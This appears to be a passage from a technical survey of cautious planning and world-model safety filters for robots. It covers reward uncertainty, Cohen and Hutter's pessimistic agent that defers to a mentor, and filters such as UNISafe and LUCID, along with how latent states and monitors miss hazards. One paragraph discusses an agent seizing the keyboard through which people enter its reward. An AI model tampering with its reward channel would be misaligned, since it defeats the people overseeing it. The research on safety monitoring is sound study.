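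"Inverse Reward Design" tested a cautious planner in Lavaland, a simulated grid where a robot has to reach a target while preferring dirt to grass. The designer never considered lava, which covered 5% of the test maps. In the harder versions, the robot received 50 numbers describing each square, none of which was a label for lava. A robot that took the written reward literally often drove into the lava, while the cautious planner mostly avoided it if the designer had defined the reward directly on the 50 numbers. All the methods did much worse if a classifier had first sorted each square into dirt, grass or target, because the classifier could mistake lava for the target. This is a serious limitation, since engineers often use classifiers to specify goals.

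Another version had two sensors that always agreed in training. In testing, one sensor registered some squares as the target while the other registered them as grass. The cautious planner went to a target that both sensors detected. A similar approach might have helped with the robot that held a block so that it looked slotted on camera, if the inputs had included the robot's joint positions.

The method can work only if the set of possible rewards includes one close to the intended reward. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of terrain described by its red, green and blue values, where a simple weighted sum of those values probably couldn't express the right reward. They also point out that the planner would avoid an unexpected pot of gold as readily as lava, and they suggest asking the designer about such cases. A follow-up, *Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (2023),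 found that a risk-averse planner took very safe routes with much lower rewards while it was unsure of the intended reward, and that this loss shrank abruptly once the planner was almost sure.

### Problems with assuming the worst

Worst-case planning can depend on an arbitrary choice of zero. In the fridge example, the robot could count the food it keeps instead of the food it wastes. Keeping the food would then be worth +20, 0 or −20 points, and wasting it would be worth nothing. Emptying the fridge now scores 8 in every case, while cooking half as much scores 25, 5 or −15. The differences between the two plans are the same as before, but a robot that plans for the worst case would now empty the fridge.

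Hadfield-Menell and colleagues deal with this by measuring each plan against a reference point. In their preliminary comparison, the best reference point was the average of what the robot encountered in training. In the kitchen example, that would be a fridge that still has its food, which restores the sensible answer. They expect the best reference point to depend on the situation.

Considering too many possible rewards can also make every option look equally bad. *Towards a theory of inference-time alignment with unknown rewards* (2026) gives an example in which a system must choose between two responses to a prompt that wasn't in its training data. Some reward functions consistent with the data reward only the first response, and others reward only the second. If the system scores each response by the lowest reward any of these functions gives it, both score zero and it has no basis for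 choosing the good one. A robot that learned from a household's verdicts on burritos could have the same problem with two new recipes.

### Cohen and Hutter's pessimistic agent

Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, limit the worst case to the more probable possibilities and give the agent someone to turn to. Their world-models predict rewards as well as observations. At each step, the agent does the following:

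1. It ranks the world-models by how probable they are given everything so far, and keeps the most probable ones until their probabilities add up to more than β, such as 0.95.
2. It finds the policy with the highest expected reward in the worst of these models.
3. It decides whether to let a mentor, such as a person, choose the action. To do this, it samples one world-model and one model of the mentor, and works out how much reward the mentor would get. The mentor takes over if this exceeds the agent's worst-case value by more than a random margin, or if the worst-case value is zero, the lowest possible.

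Let E be an event that has never happened, such as the robot emptying the fridge. The main theorem states that the probability that the agent never causes E for the first time is at least

1 − (1−β) / (c_E · w(μ))

Here w(μ) is the probability that the agent initially gives to the true world-model μ. The proof uses a twin of μ, a world-model that is identical until E happens, after which the reward is zero forever. No observation before E can distinguish the two, so until then the twin stays c_E times as probable as μ. If β is high enough for the agent to keep the twin in its set, causing E has a worst-case value of zero, so the agent does something else or lets the mentor choose.

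The twin can match the truth about everything physical, even after E, and differ only in the reward. The argument therefore applies to the emptied fridge, where the robot forecasts the result correctly but can't rule out that the household would hate it. Nobody has to describe E in advance or recognise it when it happens.

The required β can be very close to 1. If w(μ) = 0.1 and c_E = 0.001, a 99% guarantee needs β = 0.999999. Cohen and Hutter suggest letting the mentor act for a while first, which would make the true model more probable and lower the required β.

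Every plan is new if described in enough detail, and the theorem also suggests a way to handle this. If simple world-models start out more probable, a complicated event, such as using exactly 412.6 grams of beans, has a tiny c_E. The agent can then ignore this kind of novelty while still avoiding unprecedented events that are easier to describe. But there is equally little protection against a harm that takes a long description to specify.

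The guarantee has other conditions:

- The true world-model must be among those the agent considers.
- The set of models must be rich enough to include the twin, so checking whether E has happened can't take more computation than the models allow.
- The mentor must be trustworthy, because once the mentor has caused E, the theorem no longer stops the agent from causing it.

In the long run, the agent earns at least as much as its mentor, and the probability that it defers approaches zero. It can also do better than the mentor. Cohen and Hutter describe a mentor who flips a fair coin to choose heads or tails, although heads earns 1 and tails only 1/2. The agent ends up choosing heads more than half the time, whatever the value of β. As β approaches 1, it becomes almost certain never to take an action that the mentor would never take. But unlike a quantilizer, it has no limit on how often it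 takes actions that the mentor takes rarely, so it might leave meat out overnight far more often than the cook does.

Cohen and Hutter also consider an agent that might take control of the keyboard on which people enter its reward. In one world-model, the reward is whatever someone types, and in another it is how satisfied the people are. A pessimistic agent that keeps both models would expect little reward from seizing the keyboard, since this wouldn't satisfy anyone. They call this argument informal, and think the worry that the agent might seize the keyboard deserves more weight than the argument that it wouldn't.

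The agent is practical only with a very simple set of world-models, because computing the probabilities is otherwise intractable. The results about matching the mentor also don't establish how long the matching takes. Cohen and Hutter hope that approximations that need less computation will keep some of the benefits. MOReL's ensemble could be seen as a crude approximation of this kind, but its four networks share a reward function, so none of them can be the twin that makes the agent avoid emptying the fridge.

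## Wrong predictions that look familiar

A planner that avoids unfamiliar outcomes can judge only the outcomes its world model predicts. If the model wrongly predicts a familiar outcome for an unfamiliar action, that error gives the plan a low novelty score.

*Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) gives an example with a simulated car that has to avoid two areas. The world model's training data never show the car entering one of them. When the model predicted what would happen if the car drove into that area, it showed the car jumping from there to a safe place. A novelty score for that final state would be low, because the training data contain many images of the car in safe places.

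Generative world models often turn unfamiliar inputs into familiar outputs in this way. The kitchen robot's model may have learned from hundreds of dinners that ended with a burrito on a plate and a tidy floor, so it may predict the same ending for plan D despite the new machinery. A score that covers the whole kitchen can reflect the machine's waste only if the model predicts that waste.

The false jump also affects decisions the car makes before it reaches the hazard. Seo and colleagues were building a safety filter, a check that lets a proposed action through or replaces it with a safer backup. Leaving out a discount factor, such a filter gives each latent state z the value

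V(z) = min{ℓ(z), max over a of V(z′)}

where ℓ(z) is negative if z is a failure and positive otherwise, and z′ is the predicted state after action a. V(z) is the worst moment on the best path still open to the car. A car that is too close to an obstacle to turn away hasn't crashed yet, so ℓ is positive, but V is negative because every path leads to a crash. If the model predicts that the car will jump clear, V becomes positive and the filter lets the car drive on.

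### Scoring the step instead of its result

Driving into the hazard is unfamiliar even if the predicted result isn't. UNISafe, the filter that Seo and colleagues propose, therefore scores each combination of latent state and action. It uses an ensemble, as MOReL does, but each of its five or ten small networks predicts a bell curve of possible next states instead of a single one. The uncertainty score is

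u = H(the pooled predictions) − the average of H(each network's prediction)

where H is entropy, a measure of how spread out a distribution is. The first term is the total uncertainty. The second is the randomness that each network expects, so subtracting it leaves the epistemic uncertainty.

With two networks whose bell curves both have standard deviation s and have centres a distance d apart, UNISafe's version of entropy gives

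u = −log[(1 + e^(−d²/4s²))/2]

If both networks predict that a toaster will pop up after 150 seconds, with a standard deviation of 15 seconds, then d = 0 and u = 0, however unpredictable the toaster is. If one network predicts a pan temperature of 120 degrees on a new hob and the other predicts 310, each with a standard deviation of 10 degrees, u is about 0.69, nearly the maximum for two such networks.

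UNISafe then needs a threshold ε for u. Seo and colleagues set it by conformal calibration, which uses held-out examples to fix a chosen error rate. For each of 500 held-out runs of the car, they found the level of u that 95% of the steps stayed within, and they used the 476th smallest of these levels as the threshold. If a new run comes from the same source, there is at least a 95% chance that at least 95% of its steps will stay within the threshold. This limits false alarms in ordinary runs, but it doesn't guarantee that the filter will catch unfamiliar steps, because the calibration data included no examples of them.

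Finally, UNISafe counts a step that is too uncertain as a failure, by replacing ℓ(z) with

min{ℓ(z), κ(ε − u)}

where κ is a positive constant. Because V looks ahead, the filter now also avoids states from which every path leads to an uncertain step. This resembles MOReL's HALT state, except that the filter leaves the robot's usual policy alone until a proposed action looks dangerous. Seo and colleagues also describe a version that stops the robot if even the backup action is too uncertain.

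### Tests with a car, blocks and Jenga

To test the score, Seo and colleagues trained a world model on 1,000 runs in which the car never entered the failure region. They knew how the car really moved, so they could calculate which states were unsafe. The table shows the share of safe and unsafe states that each filter classified correctly, and how often the car stayed safe when it followed the filter's own policy.

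| What the filter scores | Safe states recognised | Unsafe states recognised (true-negative rate) | Safe runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rarity of the latent state | 0.99 | 0.56 | 0.64 |
| Rarity of the latent state and action | 0.98 | 0.87 | 0.77 |
| Ensemble disagreement, randomness included | 0.88 | 0.97 | 0.94 |
| Ensemble divergence (UNISafe) | 0.93 | 0.95 | 0.97 |

The top two rows are the clearest evidence for scoring the action, because their methods differ only in whether they score it. The bottom two rows have similar results, probably because this car's motion involves little randomness. The threshold also mattered, since raising it by 0.3 cut UNISafe's true-negative rate from 0.95 to 0.43.

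UNISafe also helped with a hazard that appeared only rarely in the training data. The training set had 1,000 expert runs that avoided an obstacle and 50 random runs, a few of which hit it. LatentSafe, a filter with no uncertainty check, misclassified 30% of unsafe states as safe, compared with 5% for UNISafe. Across 181 starting points where the car faced the obstacle, it stayed safe 63% of the time with LatentSafe and 82% with UNISafe. With 500 or more random runs in the data, the two filters were equally accurate.

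The next test used a simulated robot arm that had to pull the middle block out of a stack of three and leave the top block on the bottom one. In some trials, the arm ran out of time before finishing but knocked nothing over.

| Filter | Success | Failure | Unfinished |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.58 | 0.41 | 0.01 |
| LatentSafe | 0.68 | 0.30 | 0.01 |
| UNISafe | 0.72 | 0.20 | 0.08 |
| UNISafe, randomness included in the score | 0.54 | 0.18 | 0.28 |

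UNISafe halved the failures but left more tasks unfinished. It overrode 38% of the arm's actions, compared with 7% for LatentSafe. With another policy, trained by imitation, failures fell from 44% to 15%, but unfinished tasks rose more sharply, from 4% to 28%. Including randomness in the score also left 28% unfinished, which is why separating the two kinds of uncertainty matters more here than it did for the car.

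The filter seems to protect better than a penalty like MOPO's. Seo and colleagues trained a policy for the block task with such a penalty, and it failed in 63% of trials. Adding UNISafe reduced the failure rate to 26%, although a third of the trials then went unfinished.

They also tested a real robot arm playing Jenga, a game in which players pull blocks from a tower without toppling it. The arm replayed 50 recorded action sequences that had brought the tower down. The tower fell in 8% of the replays with UNISafe and 82% with LatentSafe. A filter should interrupt every one of these sequences, so the test doesn't measure how often UNISafe interferes with good play. The blocks also started in nearly the same arrangement each time.

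### Errors that grow while uncertainty falls

An unfamiliar step may set off an alarm only briefly. In *Biased Dreams*, Berger, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026) used four simulated tasks, such as walking and balancing a pole, to study the type of world model that UNISafe uses. They started predictions from familiar and unfamiliar states and ran them for 50 steps without new observations. They then took the same actions in the simulator and measured how far the predicted body positions were from the real ones.

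When predictions started from unfamiliar states, ensemble disagreement was high at first but quickly fell to normal levels, even as the prediction errors grew. The predictions seemed to drift towards familiar regions of the latent space, whether or not the robot would go there. The networks then agree about the steps that follow because those steps are familiar too. A filter that checks every step can still flag the plan at the start, but if the uncertainty there falls just below the threshold, later steps are unlikely to reveal the mistake.

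Predictions that started from familiar states are more worrying because their errors also grew, but uncertainty stayed low throughout and gave no early warning. Seo and colleagues acknowledge that UNISafe can treat a transition as familiar even when the model predicts it wrongly. They add that the ensemble is separate from the world model and may not reflect the model's real uncertainty.

The drift can make bad plans look attractive. Berger and colleagues found that predicted rewards were systematically higher than the rewards the same actions earned in the simulator. They suggest that a trained robot spends much of its time where it performs well, so the regions it knows well tend to be those with high rewards.

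Models that predict joint positions and speeds directly behave differently. In a comparison on a running robot, such a model made unstable predictions after an unfamiliar start, and its uncertainty was high. MOPO got its good results with models of this kind, so those results don't show that ensemble disagreement will work as well in a latent space learned from images. The evidence for the drift comes partly from plots of the latent space, and Berger and colleagues present the drift as an observation that still needs a formal explanation. They suspect that better uncertainty estimates won't be enough and that the latent model itself has to change.

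### Three kinds of hallucination

Researchers call a plausible but false prediction a hallucination, borrowing the word from work on language models. Hansen and Wang (2026), in *Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable*, distinguish three kinds according to where the error arises:

- **Perceptual:** the encoder and decoder misrepresent the scene before any prediction begins. Given an unfamiliar maze, they may reproduce the walls of a maze from the training data.
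- **Action-marginalised:** the prediction hardly depends on the action. The model produces a believable video of what usually happens next, whatever the robot does.
- **Scene-diverging:** over several steps, the model predicts something physically impossible, such as the ball in the video game Pong jumping back into play after a point.

The jumping car looks like the third kind. A model that predicted a tidy kitchen whether or not the robot switched on the machine would be the second kind.

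To study these errors, Hansen and Wang built MMBench2, a dataset of 65,600 runs (427 hours of video) from 210 simulated tasks. They trained a world model with 350 million parameters on 200 of the tasks and kept 10 for testing. They then computed three warning signals, none of which needs labelled errors or extra training:

- **Round-trip error:** decode the predicted latent state ẑ into an image, encode that image again and measure the change, ‖ẑ − Encode(Decode(ẑ))‖.
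- **Instability:** this model makes a prediction by removing noise from a random starting point in several stages. The signal is how much its estimate of the final result changes between the later stages.
- **Variation between attempts:** repeat the prediction with different random noise and measure how much the results vary.

All three signals rise when a lot is moving in the scene, so Hansen and Wang divide them by the usual amount of motion. On 9,000 held-out sequences of 24 frames, each signal then had a rank correlation of about −0.80 with prediction quality, so higher signals generally went with worse predictions. That is strong enough to be useful, but part of the correlation may come from some of the 200 tasks in the data being harder to predict than others. A planner needs to pick out the bad prediction among many plans for the same task, which could be more difficult.

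Another approach is to check whether the predicted state could follow from the present one. Alrasheed, Yazdan Parast and colleagues (2026), in *MEND*, separate states that no action could produce, such as the robot being on the far side of a wall, from states that some other action would have produced. They write the probability of a next state z′ as

p(z′ | z, a) ∝ p(z′ | z) · p(a | z, z′)

The first factor is low if z′ can't be reached from z at all, as when a pan in the kitchen fills itself. The second is low if z′ is reachable but action a doesn't explain the change, as when a pan simmers gently after the robot turns the gas to full.

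Alrasheed and colleagues trained a network on real transitions to estimate how far a prediction is from the states reachable from z. In two simulated navigation tasks, it detected hallucinations with an accuracy of up to 0.80 (0.5 is chance). The detector used only the first factor, and adding the second helped little. This method suits the jumping car well, because the car lands in a familiar place that it couldn't have reached in one step. But if the car's position before the jump is outside the training data, the network's estimate may be unreliable.

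### Whether missing data is the cause

Hansen and Wang argue that all three kinds of hallucination come mainly from gaps in the training data. On four tasks they mapped, round-trip error was highest in states the data rarely covered. They continued training with every task sampled equally often, instead of favouring tasks with long videos. This improved average prediction quality, made the model more sensitive to actions and lowered all three warning signals.

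In their larger test, they collected 50 new runs for each of the 10 unseen tasks and continued training. The table compares ways of choosing the actions in those runs. Prediction quality is in decibels relative to a forecast in which nothing moves, so a negative number means the prediction was worse than that forecast. The planning score runs from 0 to 1, and random behaviour scored 0.118.

| Source of the new runs | Prediction quality | Planning score |
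|---|---|---|
| No new runs | −12.52 | 0.276 |
| Doing nothing | +0.66 | 0.163 |
| Random actions | +2.66 | 0.228 |
| Actions with a high warning signal | +3.00 | 0.325 |
| Expert policy | +2.84 | 0.362 |
| Human play | +3.89 | 0.362 |
| All of these | +4.02 | 0.390 |

More data clearly reduced the errors. Random actions also greatly improved the predictions, but the planning score fell from 0.276 to 0.228. The scores come from only three attempts per task, so this drop could be chance. It may also mean that a model can become more accurate on average without becoming more accurate about the states that matter for planning.

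These results support the claim that missing data is a major cause, but they don't rule out other causes. Berger and colleagues found errors from familiar starting points, which suggests that the model's design matters too. Hansen and Wang worked only in simulation, and they leave open whether their findings hold for much larger models or real robots.

A robot that uses the warning signals to collect data deliberately chooses the plans it is worst at predicting, instead of avoiding them. This is harmless in a simulator, but in a kitchen the robot could end up running plan D's machine to find out what happens.

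### Adjusting to errors during operation

Sometimes nothing in the robot's input reveals that the prediction is wrong. In *When World Models Lie*, Cao and Bansal (2026) added a slippery zone to the simulated car's map. The car moved 1.5 times as fast there as in training. UNISafe's uncertainty score didn't respond when the car entered the zone, and it stayed below the threshold until the car crashed. The position and steering were familiar, so the networks all made the same wrong prediction.

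Cao and Bansal's filter instead measures the model's errors as they occur. After each step, it compares the latent state ẑ that the model predicted with the state z that the encoder infers from the new observation:

e = ‖z − ẑ‖

The filter uses recent prediction errors to set a radius q around the next prediction, and caps the radius at a maximum set from held-out runs. It then takes the lowest safety value V of any state within that radius. When predictions are accurate, the radius can shrink and the filter interferes less.

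A parameter α controls the radius, with lower values making it larger. After each step, the filter updates it:

α_next = α + λ(α_target − miss)

where miss is 1 if the error exceeded q and 0 otherwise. In a simulated task with a robot arm, Cao and Bansal used a target of 0.2 and λ = 0.05. Each miss therefore lowers α by 0.04 and each success raises it by 0.01, which balances out when one step in five is a miss. On the slippery map, the errors rose as soon as the car entered the zone, and the filter steered it away from the obstacle in time.

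The arm had to put a globe on a shelf without toppling a vase. When Cao and Bansal disturbed the timing of the world model or delayed its observations, UNISafe had the fewest failures but often left the task unfinished, because it kept classifying the situation as unfamiliar until the arm stalled. Cao and Bansal's own filter had the highest success rate in these conditions. UNISafe's score was too low for the slippery car and too high for the arm, even though both had a model that predicted badly.

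When a real robot arm tipped a tomato from a dustpan into a bin, both filters coped well with a sudden jerk, an unfamiliar action. When observations arrived ten frames late, the new filter rescued about twice as many failing runs as the best alternative.

The theoretical guarantee is weak. With the settings for the simulated arm, errors have at least a 95% chance of staying within the radius for all but a fraction 0.3 + 17/T of a run's T steps, which is 47% of a 100-step run. The guarantee also assumes that new runs resemble the calibration runs, and it covers prediction errors, not accidents.

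A more basic limit is that the filter reacts only after an error has happened. It works for a car that slides a little before it hits anything, but not when the first wrong prediction does the damage. It would also miss plan B, because the spoiled tin looks exactly as the model predicted until somebody falls ill.

### Preparing for bad luck

UNISafe excludes randomness from its uncertainty measure by design, so it evaluates a familiar but risky action by its expected result. *Modeling Latent Disturbances for Robust Decision-Making in World Models* (Seo and Bajcsy, 2026) addresses this with a method called LUCID. In the paper's example, a robot slides a fried egg from a spatula onto a plate. The same movement may serve the egg neatly or flip it over, depending on how much oil is on the spatula, which the robot can't see.

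LUCID looks for an action that works even if things go badly. If f is the model's distribution over next states and J is the cost of a state, the robot chooses the action a that minimises

max over f′ of E[J(z′)], with z′ drawn from f′

Here f′ is any alternative distribution that is close to f and assigns little probability to latent states that look unlike the training data. Seo and Bajcsy set the limits for both conditions by conformal calibration.

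Without the second test, the method predicted failures that couldn't happen. In a simulated task in which an arm slid one block onto another, the blocks' weight and friction varied, and the robot had no information about either. With one policy and no filter, the arm succeeded in 44% of trials and failed in 54%. A filter that used the model's ordinary predictions made almost no difference. LUCID raised success to 73% and cut failures to 19%. When Seo and Bajcsy removed the test for familiar states, the arm never succeeded, because the method predicted that every action would lead to failure.

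On the real egg task, LUCID's safety filter reduced failures from 44% to 13%. In another experiment, the robot sampled eight possible movements and used the world model to choose one. Allowing for bad luck in the predictions raised the success rate from 35% to 70% in 20 trials per method.

Because LUCID is restricted to familiar states, it can also predict only the kinds of disaster its world model has learned to represent, so Seo and Bajcsy recommend training on more failures and rare events. If the kitchen data contain spilled food but no fires, LUCID will allow for a spill when the robot uses plan D's machine but exclude a fire as implausible. UNISafe can reject the machine as unfamiliar without predicting a fire, provided its networks predict different outcomes from using the machine.

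## Outcome features that the model's latent state leaves out

A novelty score can miss a danger even if the world model makes no prediction errors, because the score depends only on what the latent state records. Let g(x) be the observation that the sensors deliver when the world is in state x, and let the encoder E turn this observation into a latent state. If

E(g(x)) = E(g(x′))

then every score computed from the latent state is the same for x and x′. Scoring the proposed action as well doesn't help if the action is the same in both states. Looking further ahead doesn't help either, because the predictor starts from the same latent state and forecasts the same future. The problem also affects outcomes. If a wholesome burrito and a poisoned one share a latent state, a correct forecast of one is identical to a correct forecast of the other.

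*Latent Safety Filters* (Mootz, Nili Ahmadabadi and Akhavian, 2026) describes a system whose encoder keeps one coordinate and drops another, which grows exponentially unless it starts at exactly zero. A run that starts at zero stays safe forever, while one that starts slightly above zero eventually becomes arbitrarily unsafe, even though both produce the same latent states and actions throughout. The world model predicts those latent states perfectly, so a filter that checks for prediction errors, like Cao and Bansal's, would never be triggered. No monitor that uses only latent states and actions can distinguish the two runs, however long a history it stores.

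A hidden feature is tolerable if it can do only limited harm. Let D(z) be the largest amount by which true safety can fall below that of a reference state, among the states that share latent state z. If a safety score φ(z) never overstates the safety of the reference state, then

true safety ≥ φ(z) − D(z)

and a planner can keep D(z) in reserve. If the hidden ripeness of a tomato matters by at most 2 points, the kitchen robot can insist on plans with 2 points to spare. But a tin that looks normal might contain a deadly toxin, and with a reserve that large the robot would refuse every tin.

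### Three ways to miss the spoiled tin

The robot in plan B could overlook the spoilage for three different reasons, and each needs a different remedy:

- The observations don't contain it. The tin looks like any other, and its date faces the back of the cupboard. Only another sensor or another source of information can help.
- The encoder drops it. The lid bulges slightly and the camera image shows this, but the latent state is the same as for a flat lid. A different encoder could recover the bulge from the same image.
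- The latent state records the bulge, but the novelty score hardly weighs it. Here it is enough to change the score.

Mootz, Amani and Akhavian (2026), in *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models*, prove that if two states produce the same observation, every encoder must give them the same latent state. A second encoder can therefore recover features that the first one dropped, but not features that the observation lacks.

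A novelty score can easily underweight a feature by accident. Suppose the latent state has 192 numbers that vary independently between ordinary dinners, each following a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. If the score adds up the squared distances from the average, an ordinary dinner scores about 192, give or take 20. A bulging lid that moves one number by 4 standard deviations would be obvious to someone looking at that number alone, but it adds only 16 to the score.

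Real latent states can similarly favor some features over others. Toso, Shadunts and colleagues (2026), in *JEPA-Bisim*, examined three encoders trained on large image collections. In a simulated maze, each encoder's output varied most along a direction that mainly reflected the background and layout, which had little to do with controlling the robot. A plain distance between such outputs would change more with new wallpaper than with a bulging lid.

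### What the training objective keeps

A latent state can't record everything, so the training objective largely determines what it does record. Ni, Eysenbach and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging State and History Representations*, order three common objectives by what they require of an encoder. An encoder that suffices for predicting observations and rewards also suffices for predicting latent states and rewards, and any encoder that suffices for the latter also suffices for predicting long-run value. The reverse isn't always true, so in theory predicting observations forces an encoder to keep the most information and predicting value the least.

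Even a model that learns to reconstruct camera images can lose small features, because the usual loss adds up errors over all pixels. Suppose that in an image of 64 by 64 pixels, the bulge in the lid changes 4 pixels and steam from a pan changes 400 by the same amount. Leaving out the steam then adds 100 times as much to the loss as leaving out the bulge. According to *StarWM* (2026), reconstruction overemphasises irrelevant detail, while objectives without reconstruction ignore noise but can lose key information.

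Joint-embedding models avoid reconstruction. They train the encoder and the predictor P together to minimise

‖P(z, a) − z′‖²

where z′ is the latent state that the encoder computes from the next observation. On its own, this objective has a useless solution. Ni and colleagues point out that if the encoder outputs the same constant for every observation, the next latent state is perfectly predictable. Designers therefore add a term that spreads the latent states out.

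The spreading term doesn't protect any particular feature. Toso, LeCun and colleagues (2026) prove in *Preserving Unstable Modes Through Inverse Dynamics in JEPA World Models* that both terms of the loss can reach their minimum while the encoder drops everything unstable, meaning anything that grows unless corrected. Suppose one number measures a kitchen fire that grows by 10% a second, and another, s, measures the movement of a swinging door, which halves each second unless the robot pushes the door. An encoder that keeps only s can predict s′ = 0.5s + a exactly, where a is the push, and can rescale s to satisfy the spreading term. Both terms are then at their minimum, even though the encoder has dropped a fire that will be about 300 times its original size after a minute.

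The theorem shows only that this can happen. In a test with a pole balanced on a cart, Toso, LeCun and colleagues derived a simple feedback controller from the model's behaviour near the upright position. The controller succeeded in none of ten trials with the standard objective and in all ten with their repair. But two planners that searched over action sequences succeeded in at least 90% of trials without the repair, so the latent states must have contained enough information about the pole. The repair made more difference to a simulated walking robot, which covered 9.15 metres on average with it and at most 0.66 metres without it.

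Their fix trains the model to infer the robot's actions during a short sequence from the first and last latent states. For linear systems, they prove that if the encoder's latent states allow this without error, they retain everything the robot's actions can change within that time. The training needs no hazard labels. The method could help with plan D, where the robot's own actions produce the machine's waste. It doesn't help with a tin that spoiled before the robot arrived, because the spoilage carries no information about what the robot did.

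Joint-embedding models can also favour features that are easy to predict, such as an unchanging background. *JEPA-Bisim* counters this by placing two states close together in the latent space if they lead to similar futures. This made planning more robust to new backgrounds, with latent states up to ten times smaller. But such a method could merge a fresh tin of food with a spoiled one, because the robot can lift, open and pour from both in the same way, and the difference appears only after someone eats the food.

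Latent states seem to capture small details poorly in practice. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) warns that abstraction may discard visually small details that are critical to a decision, such as a thin obstacle. *Normalizing Flows are Capable World Models* (2026) tried to reconstruct scenes from the latent states of two world models for a robot arm. The reconstructions had the right broad layout, but parts of the robot and the objects were blurred or distorted, even with a larger decoder. For an underwater robot, *Underwater C3-JEPA* (2026) found that estimates of joint angles had about twice the error when the latent state was learned without reconstruction as when it was learned with reconstruction and information about objects. In both experiments, the latent states may still have contained the details in a form that was hard to read out.

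### Training only on a proxy goal

Some world models learn to predict only rewards and values. Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, give this approach a precise form. Let v be a function that assigns a number to every state. A planner uses its model to compute

E[r + γ · v(s′)]

which is the expected reward plus the discounted value of the next state. A learned model is value equivalent to the real world, for a given set of policies and functions, if it gives the right answer for every combination of the two. The paper argues that a model with limited capacity should aim for this instead of trying to predict everything. In its experiments, models trained this way led to better policies than models trained to predict the next state. It suggests that the success of MuZero, a game-playing system, rests on the same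 principle.

Adding policies and functions rules out more models until only a perfect one remains, but a few functions rule out very little. With 100 states, ten actions and known rewards, the set of possible models has 99,000 dimensions. Requiring a model to give correct results for every policy and five functions can still leave as many as 95,000 dimensions.

A model that learns only from a proxy goal can therefore drop whatever the proxy omits. Let x be the price and appearance of a burrito, and let y be whether its tin had spoiled. Suppose the proxy reward depends on x and the robot's action a but not on y, that y doesn't affect how x changes, and that the robot chooses its actions from x alone. The value of a state can then be worked out backwards from the end of the task:

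- With one step left, the value is r(x, a), which doesn't depend on y.
- With two steps left, it is r(x, a) + γ · E[V₁(x′)], where V₁ is the value with one step left. This doesn't depend on y either.
- The same argument applies to any number of steps.

A model without y predicts all of these values perfectly, so training does not push it to include y. *Proper Value Equivalence* (Grimm, Barreto and colleagues, 2021) proves more generally that a model can predict anything about a feature that has no effect on value and still lead to an optimal policy. But the policy is optimal only for the reward that the designers supplied.

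This is a serious problem for outcome-level caution, because people wanted the novelty score partly to protect against the proxy's omissions. If the latent state is trained on the proxy alone, the score can leave out the same features as the proxy. Good performance won't reveal these omissions, since the missing features don't affect the proxy. Performance is a weak check on the model in any case. *Understanding the limits of latent world models* (2026) found that models can earn high rewards while their latent predictions are inaccurate just a few steps ahead.

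Vakalis (2026), in *What a World Model Represents Is Three Questions*, tested how much a training target adds to a model's latent state. The images showed four relevant quantities mixed with a large distraction. A simple readout of the latent state recovered 10% of the quantities' variation when the model had to predict a single value based on all four, and about 77% when it had to predict all four separately. The model kept exactly as many quantities as its target had independent parts, from one to four. In settings where reconstructing the images already captured the quantities, a single value was enough. Many world models combine reconstruction with reward prediction, so they may keep much that the proxy omits, but mostly features that are easy to see.

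### Hot wax and hidden rice

In *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?* (2025, since revised), Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy studied dangers that a real robot arm couldn't see. They distinguish an estimation gap, where the current observation doesn't reveal whether something is already wrong, from a prediction gap, where a failure is obvious once it happens but the robot couldn't have predicted it. Their safety filters used classifiers trained on labelled failures rather than novelty detectors, but the scores from both depend on the latent state in the same way.

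In the test of the estimation gap, the arm held a pan of wax on a hotplate and had to lift it before the wax passed 72°C. A filter with only a colour camera failed to lift the pan in 17 of 20 trials, while a filter that also had a thermal camera lifted it every time. The colour camera showed some melting, but the world model trained on its images could wrongly predict that lifting the pan would lead to overheating, which made lifting seem no better than leaving the pan in place.

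In a simulated version, a vehicle heated up inside a hot zone, but its colour image showed the damage only after it left. The colour-only filter learned to stop the vehicle inside the zone, where the image would never show that it had overheated. With thermal images, the filter drove the vehicle out in time.

To test the prediction gap, Kim and colleagues had the arm tilt an opaque bottle that was either empty or full of rice. They counted more than five grains outside the bottle as a spill. In 50 trials with a full bottle, the colour-only model gave a spill probability below 20% for more than half of the movements that caused a spill. A model that also used a touch sensor in the gripper made this mistake only once.

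They also developed a test for estimation gaps that doesn't require running the robot. Let Y be whether a situation is safe and X the observation. The test estimates

I(Y; X) / H(Y) = 1 − H(Y | X) / H(Y)

where H(Y) is the uncertainty about safety before seeing the observation and H(Y | X) is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. A result of 0 means that the observation reveals nothing about safety, and 1 means that it settles the matter. In practice, they trained a simple classifier on the encoder's output, which gives a lower bound.

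| Observation | Wax: information about safety | Wax: classifier accuracy | Rice: information about safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour camera | 0.221 | 0.870 | 0.962 |
| Thermal camera (wax) or touch sensor (rice) | 0.801 | 0.969 | 0.221 |
| Both | 0.853 | 0.979 | 0.968 |

Judged by accuracy alone, the colour camera looks adequate for the wax, probably because most of the examples were safe. It also looks adequate for the rice, because it can see a spill that has already happened. The prediction gap appeared only in a second test, in which the models predicted 16 steps ahead without new observations. The two rice models were about equally accurate overall, but when they disagreed about whether an outcome was safe, the one with the touch sensor was right about 75% of the time.

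Kim and colleagues repaired the wax filter without putting a thermal camera on the finished robot. They trained the model to reconstruct thermal images, as well as the colour ones, from colour images alone. The resulting filter lifted the pan in all 20 trials. But the colour images contained no more information about temperature than before, and the new filter scored only 0.15 on the information test. It had learned the right action but not exactly when to take it. On average, it intervened at an image brightness corresponding to about 67°C, compared with about 71°C for the filter with a thermal camera, and its timing varied much more.

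For the rice, they used 50 recorded spills to set the level of predicted risk at which the robot should stop pouring, aiming to let through at most about 12% of movements that would cause a spill. The colour-only filter had to stop at a predicted risk of just 2%, while the filter with touch could wait until 24%. With these settings, each filter spilled in 14% of 50 trials with a full bottle. But calibration can make up for missing information only by making the filter refuse more safe actions. When the bottle was empty and pouring was harmless, the colour-only filter allowed it in only 18% of trials, compared with 60% for the filter with touch.

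### Counting the safe actions a filter must refuse

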